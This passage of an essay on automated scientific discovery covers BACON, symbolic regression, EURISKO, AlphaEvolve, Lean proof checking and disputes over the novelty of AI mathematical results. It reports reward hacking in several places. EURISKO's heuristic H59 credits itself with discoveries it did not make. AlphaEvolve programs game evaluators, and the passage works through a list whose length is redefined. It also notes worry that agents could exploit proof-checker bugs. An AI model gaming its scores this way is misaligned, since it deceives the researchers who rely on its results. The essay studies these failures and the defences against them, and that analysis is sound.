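| 10° | 8.0° | 8.0° | 7.5° |
| 30° | 22.5° | 22.5° | 22.1° |
| 50° | 35.0° | 35.0° | 35.2° |
| 70° | 45.5° | 45.5° | 45.0° |
| 80° | 50.0° | 50.0° | 47.8° |

Ptolemy's angles of refraction rise by 7.5 degrees, then 7.0, then 6.5, always by half a degree less. Real measurements would not fit a pattern so well. Heeffer traces this one to a Babylonian method of constructing astronomical tables, so someone seems to have adjusted the observations to fit a pattern they expected. Kepler suspected that a later version of the tables had also been adjusted, because its increments were too regular. A program searching Ptolemy's figures would have got a perfect score for recovering the rule behind the adjustment.

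Heeffer's case is weaker where he suggests that the builders set up BACON's rules to find Kepler's law, because the same few rules also found the gas law, Coulomb's law and Ohm's law. The builders did admit to contriving the data for the first version, BACON.1, to fit the law. They used three invented planets with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. Heeffer points out that a quadratic also passes through all three points, but a quadratic has three adjustable coefficients and so can fit almost any three points.

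Data from a fourth planet can distinguish Kepler's law from a quadratic fitted to three. The quadratic through the real figures for Mercury (0.387, 0.241), Earth (1, 1) and Jupiter (5.203, 11.86) gives Saturn, at a distance of 9.539, a year of 33.4 Earth years. Kepler's law correctly gives 29.5. BACON.3 later found the law from realistic figures for six planets.

### What Simon's side could answer

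Herbert Simon, one of BACON's builders, had evidence that finding a law was not trivial even after the data and variables had been chosen. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1990) gave 14 people the planets' distances and periods, without labelling the columns or saying where the data came from, and asked them to find a law that summarised the numbers. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. Qin and Simon tape-recorded the participants as they worked and report that their rules of thumb for searching were similar to BACON's.

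The experiment supports BACON as an account of how people find a formula once they have the right columns. Most participants failed even with those columns, so this step takes some skill. But like BACON, they were given exactly two columns, so the experiment doesn't test the objection about choosing them. It may even support the critics, because four people who did not know the data described planets found in a laboratory what Kepler had missed for years. Their modern schooling in algebra must have helped, but so did having no other data to consider.

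Simon and BACON's other builders never claimed that the program covered all of science, and in their 1987 book, which Heeffer quotes, they guessed that inducing laws from data might take up 1 to 10 percent of a scientist's time. Heeffer finds even 1 percent high, because people rarely discover quantitative laws. King values BACON more for explaining part of the discovery process in terms a machine can carry out than for the laws it rediscovered.

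BACON could also help a little in choosing variables. Langley's *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* reports that this version could identify and ignore irrelevant ones. Its builders could therefore have added columns for each planet's colour or number of moons. Comparing every pair of columns would be little work for a computer, since ten columns make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950.

With so many pairs and only six planets, some pairs will fit a simple formula by accident. Heeffer's example of a misleading pattern is the Titius–Bode law, an eighteenth-century rule that gives the planets' distances as 0.4 + 0.3*k*, where *k* is 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time. It works quite well as far as Uranus, if one counts the dwarf planet Ceres, but it puts Neptune at 38.8 when the real distance is about 30.

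Choosing variables from a list is therefore manageable if there are enough data to rule out coincidental patterns, but making the list is harder. Somebody has to think of measuring a planet's average distance from the Sun, which means nothing to an astronomer who believes that the planets go round the Earth. The best evidence that BACON could extend the list is that it added specific heats itself, but people had designed the mixing experiments that made them detectable.

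Simon and the other builders showed that a few general rules can derive many famous laws from suitable measurements. The critics showed that finding those measurements is part of the discovery, and in Kepler's case may well have been the larger part. Coley, Eyke and Jensen (2020), in *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I*, offer a more practical way to apportion credit, which is to ask, among other things, how broadly people defined the goal, how tightly they limited the search, and how much better the program did than trying every possibility. BACON does badly on all three in the Kepler example. The goal was narrow, the data had two columns, and a program that tried every combination of small powers would have found *D*³/*P*² almost at once.

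### Physics built into the score

Researchers now call this task symbolic regression, and their programs search far larger spaces than BACON did. According to Langley, later programs have looked for differential equations in measurements taken over time, and some have combined the search with neural networks. People can shape what these programs find through the choice of score as well as the data.

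Schmidt and Lipson's *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009) tracked the motion of weights on springs and of pendulums, including a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another and the motion can be chaotic. Its program searched for quantities that stay constant while the system moves, as energy does when there is no friction. It generated formulas, kept the better ones, and altered and recombined them.

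Constancy alone makes a bad score, because sin²*θ* + cos²*θ* equals 1 whatever the pendulum does. Schmidt and Lipson therefore also required a formula to predict how the measured variables change relative to one another. A weight on a spring is the simplest example. Let *x* be its position and *v* its velocity, in units that make its energy proportional to *x*² + *v*². If some formula *f*(*x*, *v*) stays constant during the motion, then

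d*v*/d*x* = −(∂*f*/∂*x*)/(∂*f*/∂*v*).

For *f* = *x*² + *v*², the right-hand side is −*x*/*v*, which matches the motion of a real spring. For *f* = sin²*x* + cos²*x*, both derivatives are zero, so the right-hand side is 0/0 and gives no prediction. The score can therefore rule out the formula.

Schmidt and Lipson wrote that their program had found laws of motion and energy without any prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer disputed this in a 2012 comment on their paper, arguing that the scores used to find these laws already incorporated Hamilton's equations and Newton's second law.

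The spring shows why a score might need such help. If *x*² + *v*² is constant, so is (*x*² + *v*²)³, and the two pass the derivative test equally well. The test can therefore establish that something is conserved, but not which formula is the energy. To identify the energy, the score has to include some statement of how energy governs motion, such as Hamilton's equations.

The choice of variables mattered here too. Schmidt and Lipson reported that the program tended to find equations for the device's geometry when given only positions. Adding velocities led it towards energy laws, and adding accelerations towards equations of motion. People thus influenced the kind of law through both the variables they supplied and the score. The program still had to find the particular formula, with its terms and coefficients, from noisy recordings of real devices, which is a substantial result, though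 a smaller one than discovering physics without such guidance.

Building assumptions from physics into a program is fine if its builders disclose them. Udrescu and Tegmark did this with an equation finder that combined a neural network with techniques from physics, such as checking that both sides of an equation have the same units. Khalili and Bouchachia (2021), in *Toward Building Science Discovery Machines*, report that it recovered all 100 equations in a test set from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while the best earlier program had found 71. On a harder set, the success rate rose from 15% to 90%. Most laws of physics have consistent units and simple symmetries, so a program that assumes them wastes less time on formulas that could not be right. On data from another field, the same assumptions might rule out the correct formula.

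### Language models that may already know the law

Feynman's equations are a fair test for a program that hasn't been trained on physics texts, but language models have been trained on many. A model that produces Kepler's third law from a table of planets may have derived it or recalled it. Qin and Simon dealt with a similar problem by leaving the labels off their columns. Omitting labels is less useful with a language model, since the numbers 0.387, 0.723 and 1.524 appear beside the names of Mercury, Venus and Mars in many texts.

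Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the equations. Their benchmark, *LLM-SRBench*, has 239 problems of two kinds. Of these, 111 rearrange a known equation so that the model has to find an unfamiliar form. For instance, the pendulum equation could be rearranged to give length in terms of period and gravity, when textbooks usually give the period. Rearranging doesn't change the underlying law, so a model that remembers the original equation might still derive the new form with some algebra. The other 128 add invented terms to familiar ones from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science, so that no textbook contains the complete equation.

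The best system in the original tests recovered the correct formula in 31.5% of cases, but this figure is a poor guide to what models can do now. Those tests used models such as GPT-4o mini and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which were small even then, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. The benchmark's design remains more useful than the score, because researchers can invent new equations whenever the old ones appear in training data.

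A model that scores low on invented equations may still be useful for finding real ones. A physicist who sees a swing slowing down will try a friction term that depends on velocity, because such terms have worked before. A model that draws on its reading in the same way is using a good heuristic. Recall is misleading mainly when people use a model's success on famous laws to predict its success on unknown ones. For a new subject such as the inside of a neural network, where there may be no textbook law to remember, scores on invented equations are probably a better guide to how well a model will do.

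Benchmarks such as *LLM-SRBench* still test only part of the work, because people decide which variables go in the table, as they did in the Kepler example. A research agent has more freedom than BACON had, because it can take new measurements and add columns. An agent looking for the causes of sycophancy, for example, has to decide which of a model's answers count as flattery and which activations to record before it has any table to search. A benchmark that supplies the columns doesn't measure how well the agent makes those choices.

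## How programs score candidates and when the scores can be trusted

*LLM-SRBench* can score a proposed equation because the correct one is already known. A program looking for something new has no known answer to compare with, so people have to give it another way to tell good candidates from bad. AM rated its own concepts. EURISKO did too, but for its most successful project it also tested its ideas in simulated battles. Recent mathematical systems use exact checks, in which a computer determines whether a candidate has the required property. Exact checks are the most trustworthy of these scoring methods, though they cover less than people sometimes assume.

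### The heuristic that credited itself

EURISKO gave its concepts and heuristics a worth of up to 1,000, as AM had done with concepts. In its wargame project it kept two such ratings for a weapon. For the energy gun, one measured how useful the gun was on a ship, and the other measured how useful the gun's record had been to EURISKO. Only the first depended on a test that the gun could fail. Lenat explains that the gun's rating fell from 500 to 100 because simulated ships that carried it kept losing. The record's rating fell from 500 to 400 because EURISKO had spent time comparing energy guns with other weapons and got little out of it.

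EURISKO also based a heuristic's worth on its records, including which discoveries the heuristic had helped to make. One of the first heuristics it produced, H59, soon had a worth of 999. Lenat was excited, but he could not see from the rule what made it so good. He monitored it and found that whenever a new conjecture with a high worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The journalist Johnson (1984), who interviewed Lenat for *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, gives a slightly different version, in which the rule looked through the new concepts for those with the highest worth and put its name in the slot for their creator. In both versions, H59's rating rose although it had contributed nothing.

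Researchers now call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure. It didn't require any intent, because EURISKO made new rules by altering old ones and favoured those with high ratings. A rule that changed the credit records could gain a high rating much more easily than one that had to find something.

Lenat had trouble preventing this because any safeguard he added would also be code, and EURISKO's rules had full access to the program's code. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. This protected the safeguards, but it could not make the ratings a better measure of what was worth finding.

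In what Lenat calls an ill-advised experiment, EURISKO produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

A program's ratings of its own work can still be right. People inspected EURISKO's mathematical concepts and agreed with its ratings of which were interesting, but that inspection is the reason to trust the ratings. AM's ratings, however, did not keep it from spending time on poor concepts. Lenat told Johnson that after AM's first 200 or so discoveries, the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and that AM was defining such things as numbers that are both odd and even.

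### How EURISKO won a wargame

In 1981 Lenat entered EURISKO in a national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction wargame. Each player designed a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion imaginary credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. The battles required little tactical skill, so the better-designed fleet usually won. Each ship had about 50 features, most with about ten options, so there were something like 10⁵⁰ possible designs for one ship. A fleet could have up to 100 ships.

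Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, including armour, agility, meson guns and the general idea of a game. He also supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. This was a sensible choice, since the game's designers had calculated that about 20 such ships made the best possible fleet, and most human players brought something similar.

EURISKO altered the fleet and simulated a battle between two versions, which took from 2 to 30 minutes. It then compared the winner with the loser and wrote several general rules that would each have favoured the winner. It tested these rules against its records of earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that followed one of the rules and broke the others, and had them fight. The first changes were random, but the results soon showed that having more ships, smaller ships or thicker armour was better. Johnson puts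 the total at about 10,000 battles, and Lenat puts the computing time at 1,300 hours.

Lenat scored EURISKO's results himself, in addition to the simulator. He left the program running overnight and went through the results each morning, deleting heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he understood and liked. He split the credit for the win about 60/40 between himself and EURISKO, and added that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them, while he recognised the rest and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of time. The split is an estimate, and measuring it would have required comparing these runs with others in which nobody pruned the heuristics.

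The final fleet had 96 ships. About 75 were of one type, slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons instead of one large gun. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left EURISKO with 81 ships and its opponent with 15. The numbers were 70 and 11 after the second exchange, and 46 and 1 after the fourth. Most opponents resigned well before that. EURISKO won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game.

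Some of the fleet's advantages came from oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

Another advantage was a tiny, agile ship that almost nothing could hit. EURISKO found it when a lifeboat in one simulation outlasted the rest of its fleet. Under the 1981 rules, a losing player could leave such a ship in the front line, withdraw and repair all the others, and restart the battle as often as necessary. When Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, the opponent did a few calculations and surrendered without fighting.

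The organisers changed the rules for 1982. They banned repairs during battle, among other things, and Lenat told Johnson that they published the final version only about a week before the tournament. Many of EURISKO's best designs were now illegal or useless, but some of its more general heuristics still worked. One was that the right choice is usually close to an extreme but not at it. The new ships were fast and had no armour, and EURISKO won again. According to Lenat, the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stopped entering.

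The simulator was close to an ideal scorer for winning the tournament, because the real battles followed the same rules as the simulated ones, but it would have been a bad scorer for designing warships. Lenat wrote that EURISKO had found "unrealistic loopholes" rather than fundamental rules of ship design, and that its findings might have little application to real navies. The change of rules supports him, since a sound principle of naval design should not stop working when a game's rules change. This did not trouble Lenat, whose aim was to win. He suggested that people might know the program had "arrived" when it first failed to win, presumably because a program with common sense about ships would overlook the loopholes, as the human players had.

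### What a simulator cannot show

Lenat concluded more generally that a discovery program cannot get beyond the knowledge its builders put into the simulator. A program that experiments in a simulator built on Newton's laws may find those laws, or the equivalent mathematics that Lagrange worked out in the eighteenth century, but it will not find Einstein's laws.

Mercury's orbit illustrates this, though the example is not Lenat's. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun. Under Newton's laws, the pull of the other planets accounts for most of this movement but leaves about 43 arcseconds a century (roughly a hundredth of a degree) unexplained. Astronomers knew of the discrepancy for decades before Einstein's general relativity explained it. A Newtonian simulator would not reproduce the discrepancy, because its Mercury obeys Newton's laws exactly. If a program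 scored both theories against the simulator's output, Newton's would get a perfect score and Einstein's a slightly lower one, and running the simulator for longer would not change that ranking.

A simulator can still surprise the people who built it. Traveller's designers wrote the rules and ran a detailed mathematical model of them, but they missed the kind of fleet that beat everyone. People seldom work out all the consequences of a set of rules, so simulators are useful for finding them, though they can't test whether the rules are true.

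Lenat's work on microchips partly addressed this problem by involving James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer who knew what people could build. EURISKO designed three-dimensional circuits in simulation, and about one in 500 plausible candidates turned out to be interesting. One was a memory cell which, Lenat wrote, would work most efficiently on the surface of a Möbius strip, a band with a half-twist in it. The design was a legitimate answer to a question about circuit layout but of little use to a chip manufacturer. Gibbons decided early on that the program was working at the wrong level of detail, and he took on the task of finding ways to build its interesting designs in hardware.

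### Language models with an automatic evaluator

In some branches of mathematics, a program can check a candidate completely without a simulator. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, relied on this. People wrote an evaluator, a program that scores any proposed solution. A language model wrote short programs meant to construct good solutions, and the evaluator ran and scored them. FunSearch kept the best programs and showed some to the model as examples to improve on. The results were reliable even if the model was wrong most of the time, because the evaluator discarded its failures.

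FunSearch's best-known result concerned cap sets. A cap set is a set of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three on a line, where lines may wrap around from 2 to 0. The problem is to find the largest one. In eight dimensions there are 3⁸, or 6,561, points, too many to try every combination. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, when the previous record was 496. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so the evaluator only has to go through the 130,816 pairs and make sure that the third point is never in the set. This check proves that a cap set of 512 points exists, but not that a larger one is impossible.

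In 2025 Google DeepMind followed FunSearch with AlphaEvolve, which could improve much longer programs. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice.

AlphaEvolve cannot modify its evaluator, which is the kind of protection Lenat added to EURISKO. But protecting the evaluator's code did not prevent reward hacking. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months. They ran more than 2,300 experiments and published several papers from them, but they frequently encountered reward hacking. In one case, a program AlphaEvolve wrote defined its own list type and changed what "length" meant for it.

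For example, suppose an evaluator scores programs on how many points they can place with no two too close together. It checks the distances between the listed points, then counts the points with Python's standard length function. A program can return a special list that contains ten well-separated points but has its length set to a million. Every distance passes, and the score is a million. The evaluator ran as written, but its author had assumed that a list's length is always the number of items in it. Copying the points into an ordinary list before counting them would close this particular loophole.

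AlphaEvolve's builders added a second AI agent that looks for known loopholes before a run begins. Bäuerle and colleagues report that it caught many of them, but new ones still commonly appeared during the search. One participant said that an experiment that seemed to be going well often involved cheating. AI agents have also gamed their scores in alignment experiments.

Even an evaluator with no loopholes may guide the search poorly. One participant wanted to slice all the edges of a figure with as few hyperplanes (the equivalent of planes in higher dimensions) as possible. If the score is just the number of hyperplanes in a complete solution, most changes don't affect it, and the search gets no indication of whether it is getting closer. The participant and AlphaEvolve's team discussed giving credit for slicing most of the edges, but the participant pointed out that a solution for 99% of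 the edges may be very different from one for all of them, so partial credit could mislead the search. The team's answer was to allow incomplete solutions but penalize each missed edge heavily. People often have to compromise like this because the score they care about is too coarse to guide a search.

### What a proof checker guarantees

An evaluator can check a cap set by going through every pair of points, but a theorem about all numbers needs a proof, because nobody can check every number. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people use software, and the most popular program among mathematicians is Lean.

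An author writes definitions, statements and proofs in Lean, usually with tools that fill in the small steps. Lean turns each proof into a complete record of its reasoning, and a small program called the kernel checks the record. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a theorem's correctness therefore does not depend on the tools used to write its proof. If a tool makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the result. The kernel checks a language model's proof in the same way, so nobody has to trust the model.

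Formal proofs used to take enormous effort. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct after checks that show what verification involves in practice.

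Dozens of people first compiled the code and got the same exported proof. They then had to make sure it proved the right theorem, because a definition somewhere in the 17 million lines could make "Riemann hypothesis" mean something easier. The community wrote a separate file containing only the standard statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Finally, several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, ran on the exported proof. They used an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

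*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the results depend on and found no errors. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because Lean also lets users add their own, and anyone can prove a theorem by adding it as an axiom.

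The checkers are programs too, and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts that people found a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, largely because AI had become very good at looking for them. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers, since two separately written programs are unlikely to share a bug. There are now 36. Breitner also wrote a checker called con-leche, which has a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can never accept a false theorem. The community used it, along with other checkers, on the Riemann proof.

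Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, whereas AlphaEvolve's programs often exploited their evaluators. One likely reason is that AlphaEvolve's users write a new evaluator for each problem, and each new evaluator can have new loopholes. Lean's kernel is the same for every theorem, so people can examine it much more thoroughly.

### What people still have to confirm

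A proof checker establishes that a proof is a proof of the formal statement. It cannot establish that the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose someone writes that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3,

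*aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*.

This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean's kernel will reject any attempted proof, so the author will eventually notice the mistake. The same mistake in a request for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would be more dangerous, because an AI could answer with zeros and Lean would accept the answer.

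The Riemann hypothesis was unusually safe in this respect. In Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, the statement is short. It amounts to this:

if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

A reader also has to trust the library's definition of ζ. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they developed the theory of ζ and stated the hypothesis, well before anyone had a proof. They also used the theory to prove a classical theorem about prime numbers, which would have been hard if the definitions had been badly wrong. Experts then vetted the statement. Neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write the statement that their proof was meant to establish.

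Other statements are much harder to check. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Xena, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and nobody has yet claimed to have checked all of the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works. This is decent evidence that no group is missing from the list, since a missing group would make the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence that no definition makes the theorem too easy to prove.

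Only some of the results in OpenAI's large October 2026 release of mathematics came with formal proofs. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 unsolved problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of these three did. A sign error of this kind would normally stop a Lean proof from compiling. Few manuscripts were withdrawn, but others may contain errors that nobody has found, and about 400 had no code to check.

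For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem, according to the Xena post. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary from partway through. OpenAI never said otherwise, and the post gives no reason to doubt the results. Still, a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside that paper could easily assume that the check covered the conjecture.

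People also have to decide whether a theorem is worth having, because Lean checks a proof of a trivial identity the same way it checks a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis was clearly important, since mathematicians had wanted a proof for more than 160 years. They still want to understand the proof, and Rubinstein is writing a guide to it for human readers with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the announcement, the draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses taken from the Lean version without proof. A much shorter formal proof, at 76,000 lines, followed on 25 November and also passed Rubinstein's checks.

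*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mathematicians advising OpenAI described its October release as "the beginning, not the completion". *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) welcomes AI's ability to prove theorems but warns that a rush to formalise everything could do lasting damage. AlphaEvolve's users had a similar concern on a smaller scale. When it found a better construction, they wanted to know whether it contained a new idea they could use elsewhere or was just a lucky configuration, and some kept their experiments running in the hope of a simpler solution.

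In all these cases, people had chosen the problem before the computer checked anything. AM had no set problem to solve and had to choose which concepts to spend time on, which is why Lenat gave it ratings for worth. A program that chooses its own questions still needs a rating like this, even if it can check every proof.

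## Telling a new result from a rediscovery

A proof checker can show that a theorem is true but not whether somebody has already proved it, so people have to find that out separately. This took no effort with AM and BACON, because everyone knew about prime numbers and Kepler's laws. It is much harder with language models, which were trained on more of the literature than anyone judging their work has read.

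### Four grades of novelty

People mean different things when they call a result new, and several disputes over AI results have come from mixing the meanings up.

| Grade | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New to the program | The program worked the result out without having it | AM's prime numbers |
| New to its users | The people running the program did not know the result | Old papers that GPT-5 found in 2025, which solved problems listed as open |
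| New to the literature | Nobody had published the result | The proof of Erdős problem 728 that GPT-5.2 Pro found in January 2026 |
| New and important | Nobody had published it, and specialists value it | The counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture that an OpenAI model found in May 2026 |

A result can have one grade in the table without having the one above it. For example, a program that finds a forgotten paper gives its users a result that is new to them, even though the program didn't work it out. Grades can also change. A result is no longer considered new to the literature once someone finds an earlier paper that reports it, and its importance may take years to become clear.

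A rediscovery is at best new to the program. Builders still like rediscoveries as tests because they know the right answer in advance. But success is good evidence of a method's power only if the program did not get the answer some other way. The answer can come from the program's design, as when BACON's builders supplied the two columns of data that Kepler's law needs, or from a language model's training data.

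Even a modest chance that the answer leaked makes a rediscovery much weaker evidence that a method is strong. Suppose, for illustration, that a strong method would find a certain law half the time and a weak one 2% of the time. If a method finds the law, the odds that it is strong go up by a factor of 25. Now add a 20% chance that the answer leaked, in which case either method would succeed. The strong method then succeeds 60% of the time and the weak one about 22%, so a success raises the odds by a factor of less than 3.

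### Omissions and unnoticed connections

DENDRAL shows how a program can produce something new without much insight. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who King says conceived and led the project, wanted a program that could list every structure a molecule might have. DENDRAL's generator took a chemical formula and produced every structure the rules of bonding allowed, without repeats. C₄H₁₀O has seven, ignoring mirror images: four alcohols and three ethers. A chemist listing them from memory could easily forget an ether. C₇H₁₆O has 72, and listing them all by hand is tedious.

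When people compared DENDRAL's output with lists that chemists had published, they found structures the chemists had left out. Few of these additions were interesting in themselves, but a complete list is useful because a chemist who rules out every structure on it but one has identified the molecule. DENDRAL's list was complete only relative to the chemistry its builders had given it, so it could never include a molecule that broke one of their bonding rules.

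Don Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome was new in a different way, because it combined findings that had already been published. Some researchers had reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others, writing for different readers, had reported that people with Raynaud's have unusually viscous blood. Nobody before Swanson had suggested fish oil as a treatment. He made the connection mostly by reading and searching databases, and later wrote programs to help with such searches.

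In 1989 DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah reported a double-blind trial with 32 patients that partly supported the hypothesis. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without an underlying disease, but not for those with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies conditions such as scleroderma. The trial was small, and fish oil has not become a standard treatment.

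Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's became a common test for programs that search the literature for hypotheses. Their builders restrict the program to papers from before 1986 and see whether it finds the link. This excludes Swanson's own paper, but the builders already know the answer when they choose the program's vocabulary and filters. Success on this one example is weak evidence unless the same settings also work on others.

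### Hundreds of thousands of predicted crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, a neural network that predicts whether a crystal would be stable, had found 2.2 million new crystals. The company listed about 380,000 as the most stable, meaning each should have a lower energy than any mixture of compounds it could break down into. It compared the find to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

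Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined a sample of the 380,000 predictions in a 2024 paper. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. More than 18,000 of the predictions contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium and actinium, which rules out most practical uses. Cheetham and Seshadri also suggested calling the predictions "compounds" rather than "materials", because they held that a material should have some demonstrated use.

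Google DeepMind replied, in a statement to the news site 404 Media, that it stood by all the paper's claims and that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals (736, by the paper's count). This is good evidence that the predictions are right. It is little evidence that they are new, because those scientists made the crystals without GNoME, and it doesn't address whether they are useful. A similar argument followed over A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that tried to make predicted compounds.

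GNoME had a precise way to score whether a candidate material was stable, but no way to score whether a chemist would want it. That judgement fell to people outside the project, and making it for hundreds of thousands of candidates is a great deal of work.

### The Erdős problems listed as open

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems scattered through his papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, collects them on a website and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 OpenAI staff began posting about GPT-5's work on them. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the wording changed. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

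Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post, and colleagues who had spread it apologised (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*).

The searches themselves were impressive. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes some of them. The solution to problem 1043 was in a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. Problem 515 followed from a more general theorem whose authors used different vocabulary and mentioned neither Erdős nor the problem. An ordinary keyword search would probably have missed both. Scientific American reported that in the following months AI tools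 helped to get about 100 problems reclassified as solved, mostly through literature search.

In December 2025 a team led by Google DeepMind made a more systematic attempt, running Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on all 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia's own checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians gave a definite verdict on 200 of these (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*).

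| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a flawed or misread version of the problem | 50 |
| Correct, and Aletheia had found the solution in the literature | 5 |
| Correct and apparently Aletheia's own, but someone had already published a solution | 4 |
| Correct, with no earlier solution found | 4 |

The number in the last row fell from nine to four as the team and outside experts found earlier solutions. None of the reductions came from mathematical errors. The longest step was checking whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the problem Erdős had meant. Feng and colleagues also judged that none of the four would make a research paper by itself, although people working with AI later extended one of them into a paper.

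They suggest that AI results on Erdős problems often turn out to be old because the solutions are simple. For example, an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered Problem 1089, though the paper's authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. A mathematician who found such an argument might not have bothered to publish it.

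The four answers in the fourth row are the hardest to interpret. The team read Aletheia's reasoning and saw no sign that it had copied the published solutions, but the system could have learned them in training. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism".

Bubeck and colleagues include a likely example. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 about an error-correcting code they had been curious about for years. After several wrong arguments, GPT-5 produced an elegant proof of a lower bound, and the two researchers then found a matching construction. They later learned that Noga Alon had published the same result nearly three years earlier, with exactly the same proof of the lower bound. When asked in a new conversation, GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper. The wrong arguments in the first conversation had made the proof look like original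 work and would have misled most people.

### How much of the co-scientist's answer was already in print

One way to avoid this problem is to ask a question whose answer exists but is unpublished. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his colleagues did this with Google's AI co-scientist, a group of Gemini-based agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. They had spent years studying certain pieces of DNA that are found inside bacteria and can spread genes linked to antibiotic resistance. These pieces build their own protein shells but need tails from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, to enter a new cell. The puzzle was how the same pieces had reached many bacterial species.

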